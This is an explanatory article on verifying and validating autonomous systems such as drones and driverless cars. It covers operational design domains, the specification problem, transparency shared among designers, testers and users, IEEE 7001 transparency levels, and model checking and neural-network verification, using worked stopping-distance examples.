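# Verifying and Validating Autonomous Systems, and What Designers, Testers and Users Need to Share

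## What it means to verify and validate an autonomous system

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses its own actions in situations that nobody programmed individually. Examples include driverless cars, delivery drones, inspection robots and some software, such as high-frequency trading programs. Before such a system operates among people, somebody has to show that it will behave acceptably. Engineers divide this work into verification and validation, often shortened to V&V.

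Verification means checking that a system meets its stated requirements. Validation means checking that the system does what its users and surroundings need, even where the requirements are incomplete or wrong. Certification is a formal decision by an authority, such as an aviation regulator, that a system meets a standard and may enter use. Assurance is confidence, justified by evidence, that a system will behave acceptably in its intended use. Certification is either granted or refused, but assurance comes in degrees and can fall after a system is certified.

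A hypothetical delivery drone shows how verification, validation, certification and assurance differ. Its requirements are to hold course in winds of up to 12 metres per second, land safely after losing a motor, and avoid any obstacle thicker than five centimetres. Engineers check the drone against every requirement, and it passes. Later, while crossing a park, it catches a kite string a millimetre thick in a rotor and falls. The verification was sound, because the drone met every written requirement. The failure was in validation, because people in the park needed a drone that could cope with thin lines in the air, and no requirement covered them. The regulator may still have been right to certify the drone, if its standard also left out thin lines. The company had assurance only that the drone was safe among obstacles thicker than five centimetres, which was a narrower claim than it believed.

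Now suppose the company adds the missing requirement that the drone detect a one-millimetre string at 30 metres. The specification is better, but the drone's cameras probably cannot meet it. The validation problem has become a verification problem, and the company has to buy a better sensor, guard the rotors or keep the drone away from parks.

### Autonomy, automation and the operational design domain

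*Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari et al., 2024) presents the views of a working group of engineers from industry, universities and government. The group acknowledges that there is no universally accepted definition of autonomy, but finds some agreement on three features: the system makes its own decisions to reach a goal, humans intervene little, and the environment is complex and unpredictable. These features do not include intelligence. A robot in an assembly plant may work alone, and even cleverly, but Leahy and colleagues call it automated because its owners control everything it can encounter, so engineers can predict each of its decisions. The same robot would need autonomy to work in a stranger's kitchen.

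In *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), the Defense Science Board, a committee that gives the US Secretary of Defense independent advice, wanted the Pentagon to stop grading vehicles by "levels of autonomy" and to think of autonomy as a capability of people and machine together. The board held that every autonomous system has human supervisors at some level and that designers set the bounds within which it governs itself. If autonomy belongs to people and machine together, testing a vehicle without realistic operators leaves out the human part of the system.

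Nobody can verify a machine for every place on Earth, so engineers state an operational design domain, which is the place, weather, speed and traffic conditions in which they designed the system to work. The term comes from the car industry, where an automated driving system is hardware and software that does all the driving within its operational design domain. For the drone, the domain might be daylight, dry weather, suburban streets and parks, and wind below 12 metres per second.

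Drawing this boundary makes the task much smaller. Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues (2022), in *On Specifying for Trustworthiness*, observe that most driving systems being considered for deployment depend on a carefully drawn domain, because otherwise nobody could specify the right behaviour. But the kite was inside the domain, because a domain limits the weather and the location without listing everything that may turn up there. A wind mild enough for the drone is also good for flying kites. Roads are relatively easy, as Leahy and colleagues point out, because they have a structure that the inside of a home lacks.

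### Why the usual method breaks down

*Certifiable Trust in Autonomous Systems* (Lyons, Clark and colleagues, 2017) describes how engineers have traditionally checked safety-critical software, especially in aviation. Engineers fix the requirements at the start. They keep the code deterministic, so a given input always produces the same output, and they restrict how programmers may write it. The coding rules for the Joint Strike Fighter, for example, forbid routines that call themselves and code that can never run. Engineers test each component alone and leave the interactions to later "integrated" tests. They require more testing where a failure could do more harm, and they leave the remaining risk to a human. Civil aviation relies on the pilot, including the remote pilot of a drone, to deal with situations that no test covered.

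These habits support one another, and autonomy weakens all of them. Determinism lets testers use a passed test to help predict later behavior, simple components make it reasonable to test each one separately, and the pilot catches problems that the tests missed.

Open surroundings are the most obvious obstacle to verifying and validating an autonomous system. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Report on Technology Horizons* (2010), a research plan for the following two decades from the office of its chief scientist, Werner Dahm, highly adaptive systems have a near-infinite number of possible states, so testers cannot try more than an "insignificantly small fraction" of the inputs. Suppose twenty features describe a drone's situation (wind, light, the position of the nearest bird and so on), and each can take ten values. That makes 10²⁰ combinations, and a simulator running a million of them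 every second would need about three million years to try them all.

The Air Force concluded that it needed new methods for "certifiable trust in autonomy" because only fairly low levels of autonomy could pass certification without them. It thought finding these methods might take a decade or more. Lyons and colleagues quote Dahm calling the lack of them the "single greatest technological barrier" to the benefits of autonomous systems. The Air Force was worried partly because an adversary with no certification rules could field such systems sooner.

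Two years later the Defense Science Board warned, in a passage that Lyons and colleagues quote, that the growth of software and the nondeterministic nature of many algorithms would "lead to prohibitive costs to test exhaustively". The board also found that test ranges were designed for vehicles that follow a path planned in advance. When a vehicle left its path, the test often ended, and in many cases the range's own termination system damaged or destroyed the vehicle. Such tests are poorly suited to a machine that is meant to change its plan. The board found, too, that no unmanned autonomous system had formally completed operational testing before its release to the field, because the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan had forced the services to deploy prototypes. The formal barrier of 2010 therefore did not always keep systems out of the field, at least those with the limited autonomy of that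 period.

Both documents offer expert judgements rather than measurements, and the counting argument is weaker than it seems, because nobody tests ordinary software exhaustively either. A routine that adds two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, but engineers trust it after a handful of tests because they can read the logic and see that it treats every pair of numbers the same way. Autonomy removes this basis for generalising from tested cases to untested ones.

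Haugh, Sparrow and Tate (2018), in *The Status of Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation (TEV&V) of Autonomous Systems*, a survey for a US-UK defence meeting, write that machine learning replaces readable steps with a trained ability that resembles a hunch. A trained network can be strictly deterministic and still be hard to test, because exactly the same input almost never recurs outdoors and the tester has no procedure to read. If a drone misses an obstacle, the fault might lie in the code, an unsuitable algorithm or the training data. The data therefore need separate checks to confirm that they represent the conditions of use and that their labels are correct and complete.

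Testing parts one by one can also fail to show that the whole system meets a requirement. Leahy and colleagues give the example of a rule that a vehicle should stop at least ten feet from a pedestrian. The sensors process signals, the planner makes decisions and the brakes control motion, so engineers have to state a different kind of requirement for each. They may verify every part and still lack an argument that connects the pixels the sensors record to the ten-foot stopping distance.

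### The specification problem

Verification needs a complete and precise set of requirements, and nobody knows how to write such a set for an autonomous system. This is called the specification problem, and it underlies the kite string example.

Driving rules written for people can be hard to turn into requirements for a program. Abeywickrama and colleagues cite Rule 163 of the UK Highway Code, which tells a driver who is overtaking to return to the left promptly without cutting in. A learner picks up from an instructor what counts as cutting in, and the driving test checks that the learner's interpretation matches everyone else's. A program needs a distance or a formula, and the right value changes with speed, traffic and road surface. The Code also tells drivers not to pull out in a way that makes another driver slow down. An engineer writing that as a requirement must assume something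 about how other drivers will behave, and any safety claim that relies on the assumption fails when they behave differently. Abeywickrama and colleagues raise a similar question about what the specification for a delivery drone should require when the drone meets conditions beyond the limits of its training.

Specifications for older machines could be incomplete because human operators filled the gaps. Haugh and colleagues note that testers have traditionally relied on operators' training and common sense for many kinds of safety, both in the field and on the test range. For example, a pilot approaching a park full of children on a windy day would expect kites, even if the aircraft's specification didn't mention them. An autonomous aircraft has no pilot to fill such gaps, so they remain in its behavior.

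Writing broader requirements does not solve the problem. Leahy and colleagues give the example of requiring fewer than one accident per million hours of daylight driving on major highways. Checking this sensible requirement through real driving would mean putting unverified vehicles on the road for a long time. Engineers instead derive requirements for the sensors, the actuators and the control system that should together achieve the required accident rate if all of them hold. Somebody then has to check that the derivation is correct and complete. The drone's makers might well have started with "do not fall on people", which covers the danger from kite strings, and omitted that danger when they derived "avoid obstacles thicker than five centimetres".

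Engineers must also specify what the system should do when it cannot achieve the desired behaviour. In another example from Leahy and colleagues, a monitor can detect that a car's brakes have weakened, but engineers still have to decide whether the car should brake earlier, stop altogether or keep to less hazardous roads.

### Updates, learning and the human safeguard

Even good results can become outdated. Haugh and colleagues warn that any change to software developed with mathematical proofs risks invalidating those proofs unless engineers redo them for the new specification. If a system keeps learning in service, repeating old tests after each change (regression testing) is not enough, because testers would also have to predict what the system might become. The surroundings change too, sometimes because of the system itself, so even an unchanged system can end up operating outside the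 conditions in which it was verified.

One response is to give the system some knowledge of its own verification, so that it can alert its users when conditions have weakened that verification. Lyons and colleagues describe a similar 2015 Defense Department strategy, in which a system would adapt its design and supply its own new verification. Leahy and colleagues consider self-reverification an ambitious goal and note that somebody must verify the part that does the verifying.

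That leaves the human as the last safeguard. Lyons and colleagues doubt that this can last, because making certification depend on a person who stands ready to take over removes most of the benefit of autonomy, and that person may be unable to handle the machine's workload when it fails. They cite a 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues, which found that performance after a failure fell most at the highest level of automation, where the machine carries out the action itself.

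### What designers, testers and users each decide

Designers, testers and users must each answer a different question about an autonomous system. The designer, who builds the system, must decide whether it works as intended. The tester, who evaluates or certifies it, must decide whether the evidence is sufficient. The user, who operates or depends on it, must decide whether to rely on it now, in the current place and weather. The user may have only seconds to decide, while designers and testers can take months.

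They also know different things. The drone's designer knows that the cameras miss anything thinner than five centimetres. The tester knows which obstacles the drone has flown against. The operator can see from the window that the park is full of kites. Anyone who knew all three facts would have kept the drone on the ground, but each party could do its job conscientiously without learning what the others knew. In 2017, Lyons and colleagues proposed that V&V should close this gap by building a shared understanding of the system among all three.

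### Trust and trustworthiness

A system is trustworthy if its properties justify relying on it, while trust is a person's willingness to rely on the system and accept the risk. Lyons and colleagues take this distinction from a 1995 model by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, and use it to contrast V&V, which tries to remove risk, with trust, which involves accepting it. A system can be trustworthy without being trusted, and vice versa. For example, operators may be afraid of a well-made drone, or trust a poor one because it has a friendly interface.

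Following Parasuraman and Riley (1997), Lyons and colleagues call relying too much on technology misuse and relying on it too little disuse. Misuse in this sense doesn't imply malice. As examples of misuse, they cite aviation accidents that investigators have blamed on overreliance on the autopilot, which can leave pilots with a poor grasp of the situation when they need to respond quickly. Disuse gets less news coverage but also causes problems. The Defense Science Board found in 2012 that the military services underused proven functions such as automated take-off and landing, and it listed operators' lack of trust as one obstacle to wider adoption.

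The remedy for both is calibrated trust, which rises and falls with how reliable the system is in the situation at hand. Suppose the drone completes 999 flights in 1,000 over the year but only 9 in 10 on days when kites are up. An operator who always expects the yearly figure will be right on average but will badly overestimate the drone's reliability on kite days.

Calibration also means that more trust is not always better. In 2012 the Defense Science Board described the difficulty as a lack of trust that autonomous functions would work as intended "in all situations", and it recommended training that explicitly builds trust. But an operator who doubts that a machine works in all situations is correct, and training that removed the doubt without improving the machine would turn disuse into misuse. In 2016 the board asked for both more trust in autonomous systems and more trustworthy systems.

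### Kinds of evidence

Haugh and colleagues sorted the research of 2018 into formal methods (mathematical proof applied to software), measurement of a system's internal states, adversarial testing and monitoring during operation. Records of service and studies of users widen the range, and each kind of evidence answers a question of its own:

- Mathematical proof: does the system, or a model of it, have a stated property in every case the proof covers?
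- Monitoring during operation: is the system within its safety limits at this moment? In runtime assurance, a simple, checked monitor overrides a complex controller that is about to cross one.
- Simulation and closed-track tests: how does the system behave in situations that testers thought to stage?
- Crash records: how often does the system come to harm or cause it in service, and how does that compare with human operators?
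- Experiments with people: does users' trust follow the system's reliability, and what information changes it?
- Accident investigations: what went wrong in this case, and which facts did the people involved lack?
- Safety cases, which are structured arguments with evidence: does everything together show that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use?

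## The case for transparency shared by designers, testers and users

Lyons and colleagues argued for a shared understanding among designers, testers and users in a 2017 article that combines psychology with control engineering and robotics. The article is a proposal rather than an experiment, so its argument depends mostly on reasoning.

### The argument in four steps

The argument begins with the limits of testing. Lyons and colleagues expect an autonomous system to show "decision initiative", which makes some of its behaviour unpredictable, and they think such systems are most valuable where conditions are uncertain. A buyer who insisted on predicting every action would therefore lose much of the system's value. That seems right about individual actions, but engineers can still establish some limits on behaviour in advance. For example, they may be unable to predict a drone's route but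 able to prove that its software never commands a height above 120 metres.

Designers, testers and users need different evidence before they can be confident in a system, because each role has its own decision to make. A certifier has to argue that the system will always behave as intended, so Lyons and colleagues expect the certifier, unlike the operator, to find the learning software the hardest part to trust. MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, also holds in *A Framework for Discussing Trust in Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (2017) that people in different roles see a system differently. In its example, a teenager raised on smartphones trusts a car to park itself more readily than a man in his sixties who still changes his own oil. This example shows only that people respond differently to the same evidence, not that they need different evidence.

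Transparency provides this evidence. Lyons and colleagues define it as communication, about the system and about the human, that promotes shared awareness and shared intent in a human-machine team. Shared awareness is a common and accurate understanding of what the system is doing and can do. People who have it can check whether they should rely on the system for a particular use, which the article calls verifying the system's trustworthiness.

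Finally, people and the machine go through varied scenarios together, including difficult ones, so that people can compare what they expected with what the machine does. The article calls this validation. Designer, tester and user then each make an informed decision about whether to rely on the system. Lyons and colleagues want to keep the existing requirements for safety-critical software. They hope the new requirements will add to these and perhaps reduce the burden of certification, though they do not estimate by how much.

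### Six kinds of information

The content of this communication comes from an earlier model in *Being Transparent about Transparency* (Lyons, 2013). Lyons observed that researchers had mostly used "transparency" to mean an explanation of odd behaviour, a reliability figure, or an account of how a system analyses data. He thought all of these useful but too narrow for a robot that works with people under stress and uncertainty. His model has six facets: intention, task, analytic, environment, teamwork and human state.

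Intention covers the system's purpose and how it treats people, including whether it may interrupt them or simply follows commands, and whether it would give up some efficiency to reduce a risk. If a robot can override a human order, Lyons wants its users to know beforehand when and why it would do so. The analytic facet covers how the system turns data into decisions. In one of his examples, a robot locates emergency zones by combining satellite images with data from ground sensors. A user who knows this can take more manual control of the navigation after hearing that the ground sensors are compromised. Lyons and colleagues would teach the analytic facet mainly in training, because explaining algorithms during a demanding task could overload the operator.

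The task and environment facets change from minute to minute, so they also need a display. The task facet covers what the system is trying to do, how far it has got, how capable it is at this job in this place, and whether it has made a mistake. Lyons describes a rescue robot that hovers over one spot for a long time. An operator who knows that it is checking a victim for signs of life will leave it alone, while one who thinks it is flying back to base will suspect a fault. The environment facet covers terrain, weather, threats and time limits, and how they affect the system's abilities. The rescue robot's sensors may detect signs of life less reliably in mountains. If the operator knows that, they can send another machine or a search party, or let the robot continue and expect less of it.

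Teamwork and human state concern the machine's information about the people. Teamwork covers which jobs belong to the human and which to the machine, and how much autonomy the machine currently has. Human state covers the operator's workload, emotions and fatigue. In Lyons's model, a robot that detects an overloaded operator might recommend that it take on more of the work, and one that detects fatigue might raise an alarm or even take control.

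### What each role needs

Lyons and colleagues turned the facets into a table of recommendations for designers, testers and users. This is a condensed version:

| Facet | Designer | Tester | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention | Design matches intended use; goal-based behaviour traces back to code | Design matches intended use; interaction style does not compromise safety or performance; tests span many contexts | Design matches intended use; interface is intuitive and encourages exchange |
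| Environment | Sensors are accurate across a sample of the specified range, and sensitive enough to changes for the system to inform the user | Sensors are accurate across the same sample; changes in sensor data trace to changes in the environment | Interface or training shows how the system senses its environment and how conditions change its abilities |
| Task | Behaviour traces to code | System meets performance standards in diverse scenarios | User can see what the system is attending to and anticipate its next action |
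| Analytic | Logic behind behaviour traces to code | Behaviour matches the system's moral programming in representative settings | Logic is clear; reasons for errors and potential errors are clear |
| Teamwork | Handovers between human and system trace to sensor inputs | Handovers come at logical decision points | System shows the division of labour and signals when the user can safely take over |
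| Human state | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

The designer's column is mostly about finding the cause of a behaviour, the tester's about performance across many conditions, and the user's about prediction. The table gives no thresholds, so a tester would have to write a requirement before failing a system for not being "intuitive" enough. It also lists what each role should have but not who should tell whom, even though the kite accident happened because nobody passed the facts on.

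### An inspection drone in fog

Suppose a company builds a drone to inspect bridges, flying close to their steel cables. Its cameras detect a cable at 30 metres in clear air but at only 6 metres in thick fog. At speed *v*, the drone covers *vt* metres during its reaction time *t* and another *v*²/(2*a*) metres while braking at rate *a*. With a reaction time of half a second and braking at 4 metres per second squared, a drone flying at 8 metres per second needs 4 + 8 = 12 metres to stop. That is safe in clear air but not in thick fog. At 5 metres per second it needs about 5.6 metres, so it can just stop in time in thick fog.

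The designer has to know how the detection distance shrinks as fog thickens, and can measure this in a fog chamber. The designer also has to know whether the drone can measure the fog around it, because a drone that cannot measure fog cannot slow down for it or warn anybody. Only users can tell the designer that bridge inspectors like to work at dawn, when traffic is light. Fog also lies on the river at that hour, but a designer who has never spent a morning with an inspection crew might treat it as a rare exception.

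The tester has to know which densities of fog the designer measured, and should try others, especially near the point where 5 metres per second stops being safe. The tester also has to establish that the shorter detection distance comes from fog and not from a dirty lens. Flying the same route with clean and dirty lenses, in fog and in clear air, would separate the two causes. The tester also needs to test the handover, checking that the drone requests a decision from the operator before it is among the cables.

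The operator has to know that fog reduces how far the drone can see, that the drone slows down in response, and what it does when slowing down is no longer enough. Training can teach the general rule, while a display shows the current state: cables visible at 6 metres, speed limited to 5 metres per second, 14 of 40 cables inspected. The operator should also know that the drone will abandon an inspection to avoid a collision (intention), that it judges distance by camera (analytic), and who has the authority to call off the flight (teamwork). If the tester never tested the drone in the thickest fog, the operator needs to know that too, or the 6-metre figure will look better supported than it is.

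The operator has been up since four in the morning and is watching a grey screen, so they may be least alert when the fog is thickest. Under Lyons's 2013 model, the machine would detect this and respond, but the row for human state in the 2017 table is blank, so nobody is assigned to check whether it can.

### Training with scaffolding

An operator can memorise the rule about fog and still misjudge foggy conditions. Lyons and colleagues cite research in which experts estimate a system's trustworthiness better than novices do, and they note that a new system has few expert users when V&V takes place. The programme therefore has to produce expertise quickly. To do this, they borrow instructional scaffolding from education research. A trainer helps learners through a task that is too hard for them to do alone, then withdraws the support and makes the task harder as they improve.

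The trainer can support trainees by slowing the scenario down, highlighting information, explaining a puzzling action, or asking them to explain their own decisions. A crew learning to use the inspection drone might start in a simulator, in light fog, at half speed, with a coloured ring on the screen showing how far the drone can see. Once the trainees can tell when the drone will slow down, the trainer restores full speed and removes the ring. Later flights add patchy fog, a weak radio link and a cable that is missing from the map, and the trainees decide without prompting whether to go on. Afterwards they question why the system acted as it did.

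Each facet has its own kind of exercise. Lyons and colleagues would introduce intention early and return to it in scenarios where goals conflict, because a machine's priorities are easiest to see when it has difficulty keeping to them. On the bridge, the owner might want the inspection finished before rush hour while the fog is getting worse. For the environment facet, trainees would watch how incomplete, conflicting or wrong sensor data affect the machine. They would also watch it do some tasks well and others badly, practise noticing its requests for help, and see its analysis work well, then adequately, then fail.

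Lyons and colleagues suggest that trainers could also track the system's true reliability and show it to trainees. This is probably more important than they make it sound, because a trainee's own experience is a small sample. If the drone fails on one foggy flight in ten, a trainee who makes 20 foggy flights has a 12 percent chance of seeing no failures. If it fails on one in a thousand, the chance is 98 percent. Trainers can stage failures, but then they have to tell trainees how rare the real ones are, or trainees will learn to underuse the system.

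Support for this method comes from research on students, human teams and simpler automation. The 2017 article does not report a trial of the whole programme with an autonomous system.

### Does this validate the machine?

Training may teach the crew exactly what the drone can do, but it does not improve the drone. The article is imprecise about what the training scenarios validate. In the abstract, they validate the system's programming, while in the body they validate the operator's trust and, in one place, the system's trustworthiness "based on operator perceptions". These are different, because operators can have well-calibrated trust in a system that is not good enough to use. If a well-trained crew correctly believes that the drone hits a cable on one foggy flight in 50, their trust is well calibrated, but the drone is still unacceptable in fog.

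In *A Conceptual Model of Operationalizable Trustworthiness for Autonomous Systems* (2026), Máté, Perez-Palacin and colleagues reviewed 128 works and divided trustworthiness into ability (whether the system dependably does what it should) and assessability (whether people can judge that ability). They classify the 2017 article as dealing with both. They also cite an earlier argument that explanations make a system more predictable to its users without making it more dependable. Under this division, transparency belongs to assessability, and someone still has to produce evidence of the system's ability.

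Much of the proposal is still defensible, for two reasons. First, training flights can also test the machine if testers choose scenarios that represent real use and compare the results with a requirement rather than the trainees' opinions. Second, risk depends partly on when people use a machine. If the drone hits a cable on one foggy flight in 50 but on one clear flight in 10,000, a crew that waits for the fog to lift cuts the risk of that job by a factor of 200 without changing the drone.

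MITRE extends this reasoning from the crew to the organisation. It recommends matching a system's authority to its demonstrated competency. Regulators do this for twin-engine airliners, allowing them to fly further from a diversion airport as the engines' record improves. The bridge drone might at first be allowed to fly only in clear air.

Waiting for clear weather works because fog develops slowly and is visible, but some failures happen much faster. If a system is moving at 8 metres per second and a cable appears 6 metres ahead, even a perfectly informed operator can't act in the three quarters of a second available. Engineers need an automatic safeguard for such cases. The article briefly mentions one, in which the system checks its own behaviour against built-in limits, corrects itself and reports to the operator.

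Rare failures without any outward sign are harder still. For example, the drone's vision might miss cables with one type of green coating, even in good light, without anyone knowing. The designer, tester and user could share everything they know and the drone would still hit a cable with that coating. Sharing only spreads what somebody already knows, so discovering such failures takes tests, proofs or experience in service.

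Lyons and colleagues also draw on a 2014 US National Research Council report on autonomy in civil aviation, which called verification, validation and certification "necessary but not sufficient" for stakeholders to trust advanced adaptive systems. People trust uncertified gadgets every day, so the claim makes more sense if it is about justified trust. Nobody should fly the drone near cables without evidence that it works, and a crew cannot tell from a certificate covering the whole operational design domain whether to fly on a particular morning. Transparency can provide that missing information, although it may not be sufficient either, because explanations can make people over-confident.

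### Tracing behaviour to code, data and requirements

For three of the facets in the table, the designer traces the system's behaviour to its code. This suits ordinary software. If the drone slows down in fog, a designer can explain why by finding the line that limits its speed when visibility falls below a set value.

When a learned network misses a cable, the error can't be traced to a particular line of code. The code multiplies and adds numbers, most of them set by training, and the same code runs whether the network finds the cable or misses it. Lyons and colleagues concede that the most promising representations, such as neural networks, are the least naturally understandable, and in 2017 they could point only to early work on visualising what happens inside these networks.

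One reply is that designers can trace behaviour to the training data instead. They can record which images they used, where the images came from and what conditions they show. If the drone misses cables in fog and only 40 of its 50,000 training images contain fog, the designers have a likely cause and an obvious remedy. They can also link every requirement to the data that should teach it and the tests that check it. They could then discover before the first flight that they have no foggy images or tests for a requirement to detect a cable at 6 metres in thick fog. The tester's entry for the environment facet needs no change, because a tester can relate changes in sensor data to changes in the weather without looking inside the network.

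These records show what the network had the chance to learn, which may differ from what it did learn, so they do not fully replace tracing behaviour to code. For example, the network might recognise cables by the bridge tower that usually stands beside them, and then miss a cable far from any tower. Engineers can check for this by removing towers from the test images, but only if they think of the possibility. For learned components, the designer's entries would be more realistic if they required links to data, requirements and tests, and did not depend on anybody being able to read the logic.

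### Graded levels in IEEE 7001

IEEE 7001-2021, a standard from a large professional body for engineers, is intended to make transparency testable. The IEEE approved it in December 2021 and published it in March 2022 (IEEE, 2022). *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) explains the draft, which came from a working group chaired by Alan Winfield. The draft defines transparency as the transfer of information from the system or its designers to a stakeholder. The information must be honest, relevant to the causes of some action or decision, and in a form that is meaningful to the recipient.

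The standard covers five groups: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certification agencies, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. Each group has a transparency scale from 0 (none) to 5. The assessor decides only whether the property that defines a level is present. Level 1 describes what a well-designed system of 2021 would usually have or could easily add, and the higher levels are meant to go beyond normal practice.

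Winfield and colleagues give short versions of two scales as they apply to robots. They leave level 5 for users undefined, but *Mind The Gap* (Schor, Norval and colleagues, 2024), which uses a draft from August 2021, defines it.

| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual on how the robot will behave in different circumstances | A device that records the situation around the robot before and during an accident |
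| 2 | An interactive visualisation or simulation | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and actuator outputs |
| 3 | An answer to "why did you just do that?" | A log in an open or industry format that includes high-level decisions |
| 4 | An answer to "what would you do if …?" | A log that also gives the reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | A continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs and context | Tools that help investigators visualise the log |

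The investigators' levels are cumulative, but the users' levels are not, so a designer may offer users a simulation instead of a manual. Level 4 for investigators requires recording reasons, which addresses a complaint in IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* that the recorders in driverless cars showed what went wrong but not why.

A level 1 system must identify itself to the public as a machine, and higher levels add warnings and information about the data it collects. Certifiers receive documents showing how the maker verified and validated the system. At higher levels they may also get a simulation of the system, its source code and everything needed to repeat the checks, including the composition and origin of any training data. Lawyers can ask about the company as well as the machine, for example whether the company has certified quality management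 and has carried out an ethical risk assessment.

Winfield and colleagues show how a company might choose its transparency levels. A fictional maker of robot vacuum cleaners wants to sell to hospitals, so it first visits them to ask about their cleaning needs. It then specifies levels 1 and 2 for users and the public, 3 for certifiers and investigators, and 4 for lawyers. It also records why it rejects higher levels for some groups. For instance, users do not need answers to "why" questions because the robot has few behaviours and can indicate them with lights and sounds.

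The standard and the 2017 table complement each other because Lyons's facets describe what people should learn about a system, while the standard's levels mostly describe the form in which they can learn it. A manual for the bridge drone could probably reach level 1 without mentioning fog. A function that answers "what would you do if the fog got thicker?" would reach level 4 even if no operator ever asked. Scenario training could show whether operators had understood the answer. The standard also treats designers as people who must provide information, so its levels don't cover whether designers have learned anything from users, such as their habit of inspecting bridges at dawn. The vacuum cleaner company learned from its customers before it began choosing levels.

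Compliance is easy to achieve because a system only has to reach level 1 for a single group. A drone with a manual but no recorder would comply. Winfield and colleagues think a claim of compliance alone is misleading and want makers to publish the level for every group. They leave the choice of adequate levels to a risk assessment for each use.

Winfield and colleagues acknowledge that some of the higher levels, including those that require "why" and "what if" answers, needed techniques that were not ready in 2021. Language models have since made fluent answers easy to produce, but the standard requires honest ones. If nobody knows why a network missed a cable, a fluent explanation could easily be false. The drafting also raised the question of whether a system is transparent if people can inspect every part of it but cannot understand the resulting behaviour. Winfield and colleagues argue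 that assessing learning systems is still worthwhile because it exposes the gaps.

In late 2021 Schor and colleagues surveyed designers of algorithmic systems, who would have to apply the standard, and then interviewed designers about the draft's levels for users. The participants thought transparency was important and difficult and welcomed help with it, but many did not find the recommendations particularly appropriate. The study measured designers' opinions, so it doesn't show whether the levels would help users.

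IEEE still lists the 2021 edition as active and shows no current project from the working group. Winfield and colleagues had hoped for offshoots in fields such as vehicles and healthcare. ISO/IEC (2025) has published a separate taxonomy of the information that different stakeholders need about AI systems.

In 2026 Máté and colleagues adopted the IEEE levels as their measure of transparency and worked through the example of a household robot vacuum cleaner. By their analysis, its users care about clean floors, a reliable return to the charging dock and the privacy of camera images. They dropped safety, security and accountability from the users' list because these have little direct effect on users' trust in such a machine, but kept them for certifiers, who need them. The example rests on the researchers' own reasoning, and they say the model still needs empirical validation and real stakeholders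 should help adapt it.

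## Mathematical proof and monitoring during operation

Somebody has to find out what a system does before anyone can be transparent about it. Testing checks one case at a time, while a mathematical proof covers every case that fits its assumptions, including cases nobody has thought of. The proof's weakness is that those assumptions may not hold for the real system. Leahy and colleagues point out that engineers often cannot prove anything about a complex system directly, so they have to work on a simplified model, which must keep every feature that matters to the requirement.

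### Model checking, step by step

Model checking is an automatic way to prove that a model never breaks a stated rule. Engineers first model the system as a set of states and the transitions between them. A state records everything relevant at one moment. For a car that brakes for pedestrians, a state might hold the car's speed, its distance from the pedestrian, and whether it is cruising, reacting or braking. A transition is a permitted step from one state to the next.

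The engineers then write the requirement in temporal logic, a notation for statements about time. The letter G means "in every state from now on", and F means "in this state or some later one". The rule against hitting anybody could be:

G ¬(distance ≤ 0 and speed > 0)

The sign ¬ means "not". The formula expresses a safety property, which requires that something bad never happens. A car that never moves satisfies it, so engineers usually add a liveness property, which requires that something good eventually happens. For example, G (road clear → F speed > 0) means that whenever the road is clear, the car eventually moves.

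Next, a program called a model checker takes every permitted starting state and works out which states can follow, then which states can follow those, and so on. Where more than one thing could happen, such as a pedestrian stepping out or staying put, the program follows every branch. It keeps a list of the states it has visited and stops when it finds no new ones. By then it has covered every possible run of the model, however long. If the list contains no bad state, the safety property is proved. If it contains one, the program prints the sequence of steps that led there, called a counterexample. Engineers often learn more from a counterexample than from a proof, because it shows how the failure happens.

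### The same car on a wet road

A car's stopping distance follows the same formula as the bridge drone's, *d* = *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*). At 15 metres per second, with a reaction time of half a second and braking of 6 metres per second squared on a dry road, *d* is 7.5 + 18.75 = 26.25 metres.

Suppose the car detects pedestrians at 30 metres. In a model with half-second steps, a car travelling at 15 metres per second covers 7.5 metres while it reacts, then slows to 12, 9, 6, 3 and 0 metres per second, and stops 3.75 metres short of the pedestrian. The model checker repeats this calculation for every lower starting speed and for pedestrians who step out at any moment. It finds no collision, which proves that the car in the model never hits a pedestrian under these conditions.

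On a wet road, the brakes may slow the car at only 3 metres per second squared. The stopping distance is then 7.5 + 37.5 = 45 metres, so a proof that assumes 26.25 metres does not cover this case. The proof contains no mistake, so running it again would not reveal the problem. If the engineers add the road surface to the model, the checker finds a counterexample in which the car is still moving at about 9.5 metres per second when it reaches the pedestrian.

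The engineers can now change the car or narrow the claim. At 12 metres per second the wet stopping distance is 6 + 24 = 30 metres, so that is the highest speed that avoids a collision in the rain, with no margin. Or they can state that a car at 15 metres per second will stop within 30 metres if its brakes achieve at least 5 metres per second squared. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues call this the assumption/guarantee style in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), the report of a research workshop. It is also useful outside the proof, because the designer knows what braking is required, the tester can measure whether wet roads allow it, and the user can learn that the guarantee may not hold in rain.

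In model checking, every variable multiplies the number of states, so twenty features with ten values each produce the same 10²⁰ combinations that are too many to test. Tools reduce the work by handling sets of states together and by leaving out detail, which works best when the system behaves the same way in many states. Model checking therefore suits high-level decisions, where the choices are few and distinct. For continuous motion, engineers can use theorem proving, in which a program helps them build a proof by logical steps. Farrell and colleagues also mention probabilistic model checking, which builds uncertainty into the model and can calculate the chance of reaching a bad state.

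### Proofs about neural networks

A trained neural network is a fixed mathematical function, even though it has no readable rules. To verify one, engineers choose a region of inputs, state which outputs are acceptable, and try to prove that every input in the region gives an acceptable output.

Much of the early work used ACAS Xu, a set of networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. The set has 45 networks, each with 300 neurons and about 13,000 parameters set in training (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). Each network takes five inputs describing the aircraft's situation and scores five possible advisories. A property might require that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Researchers wrote ten properties and checked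 four of them on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, for a total of 186 checks. Originally the checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The 2025 competition allowed 116 seconds for each.

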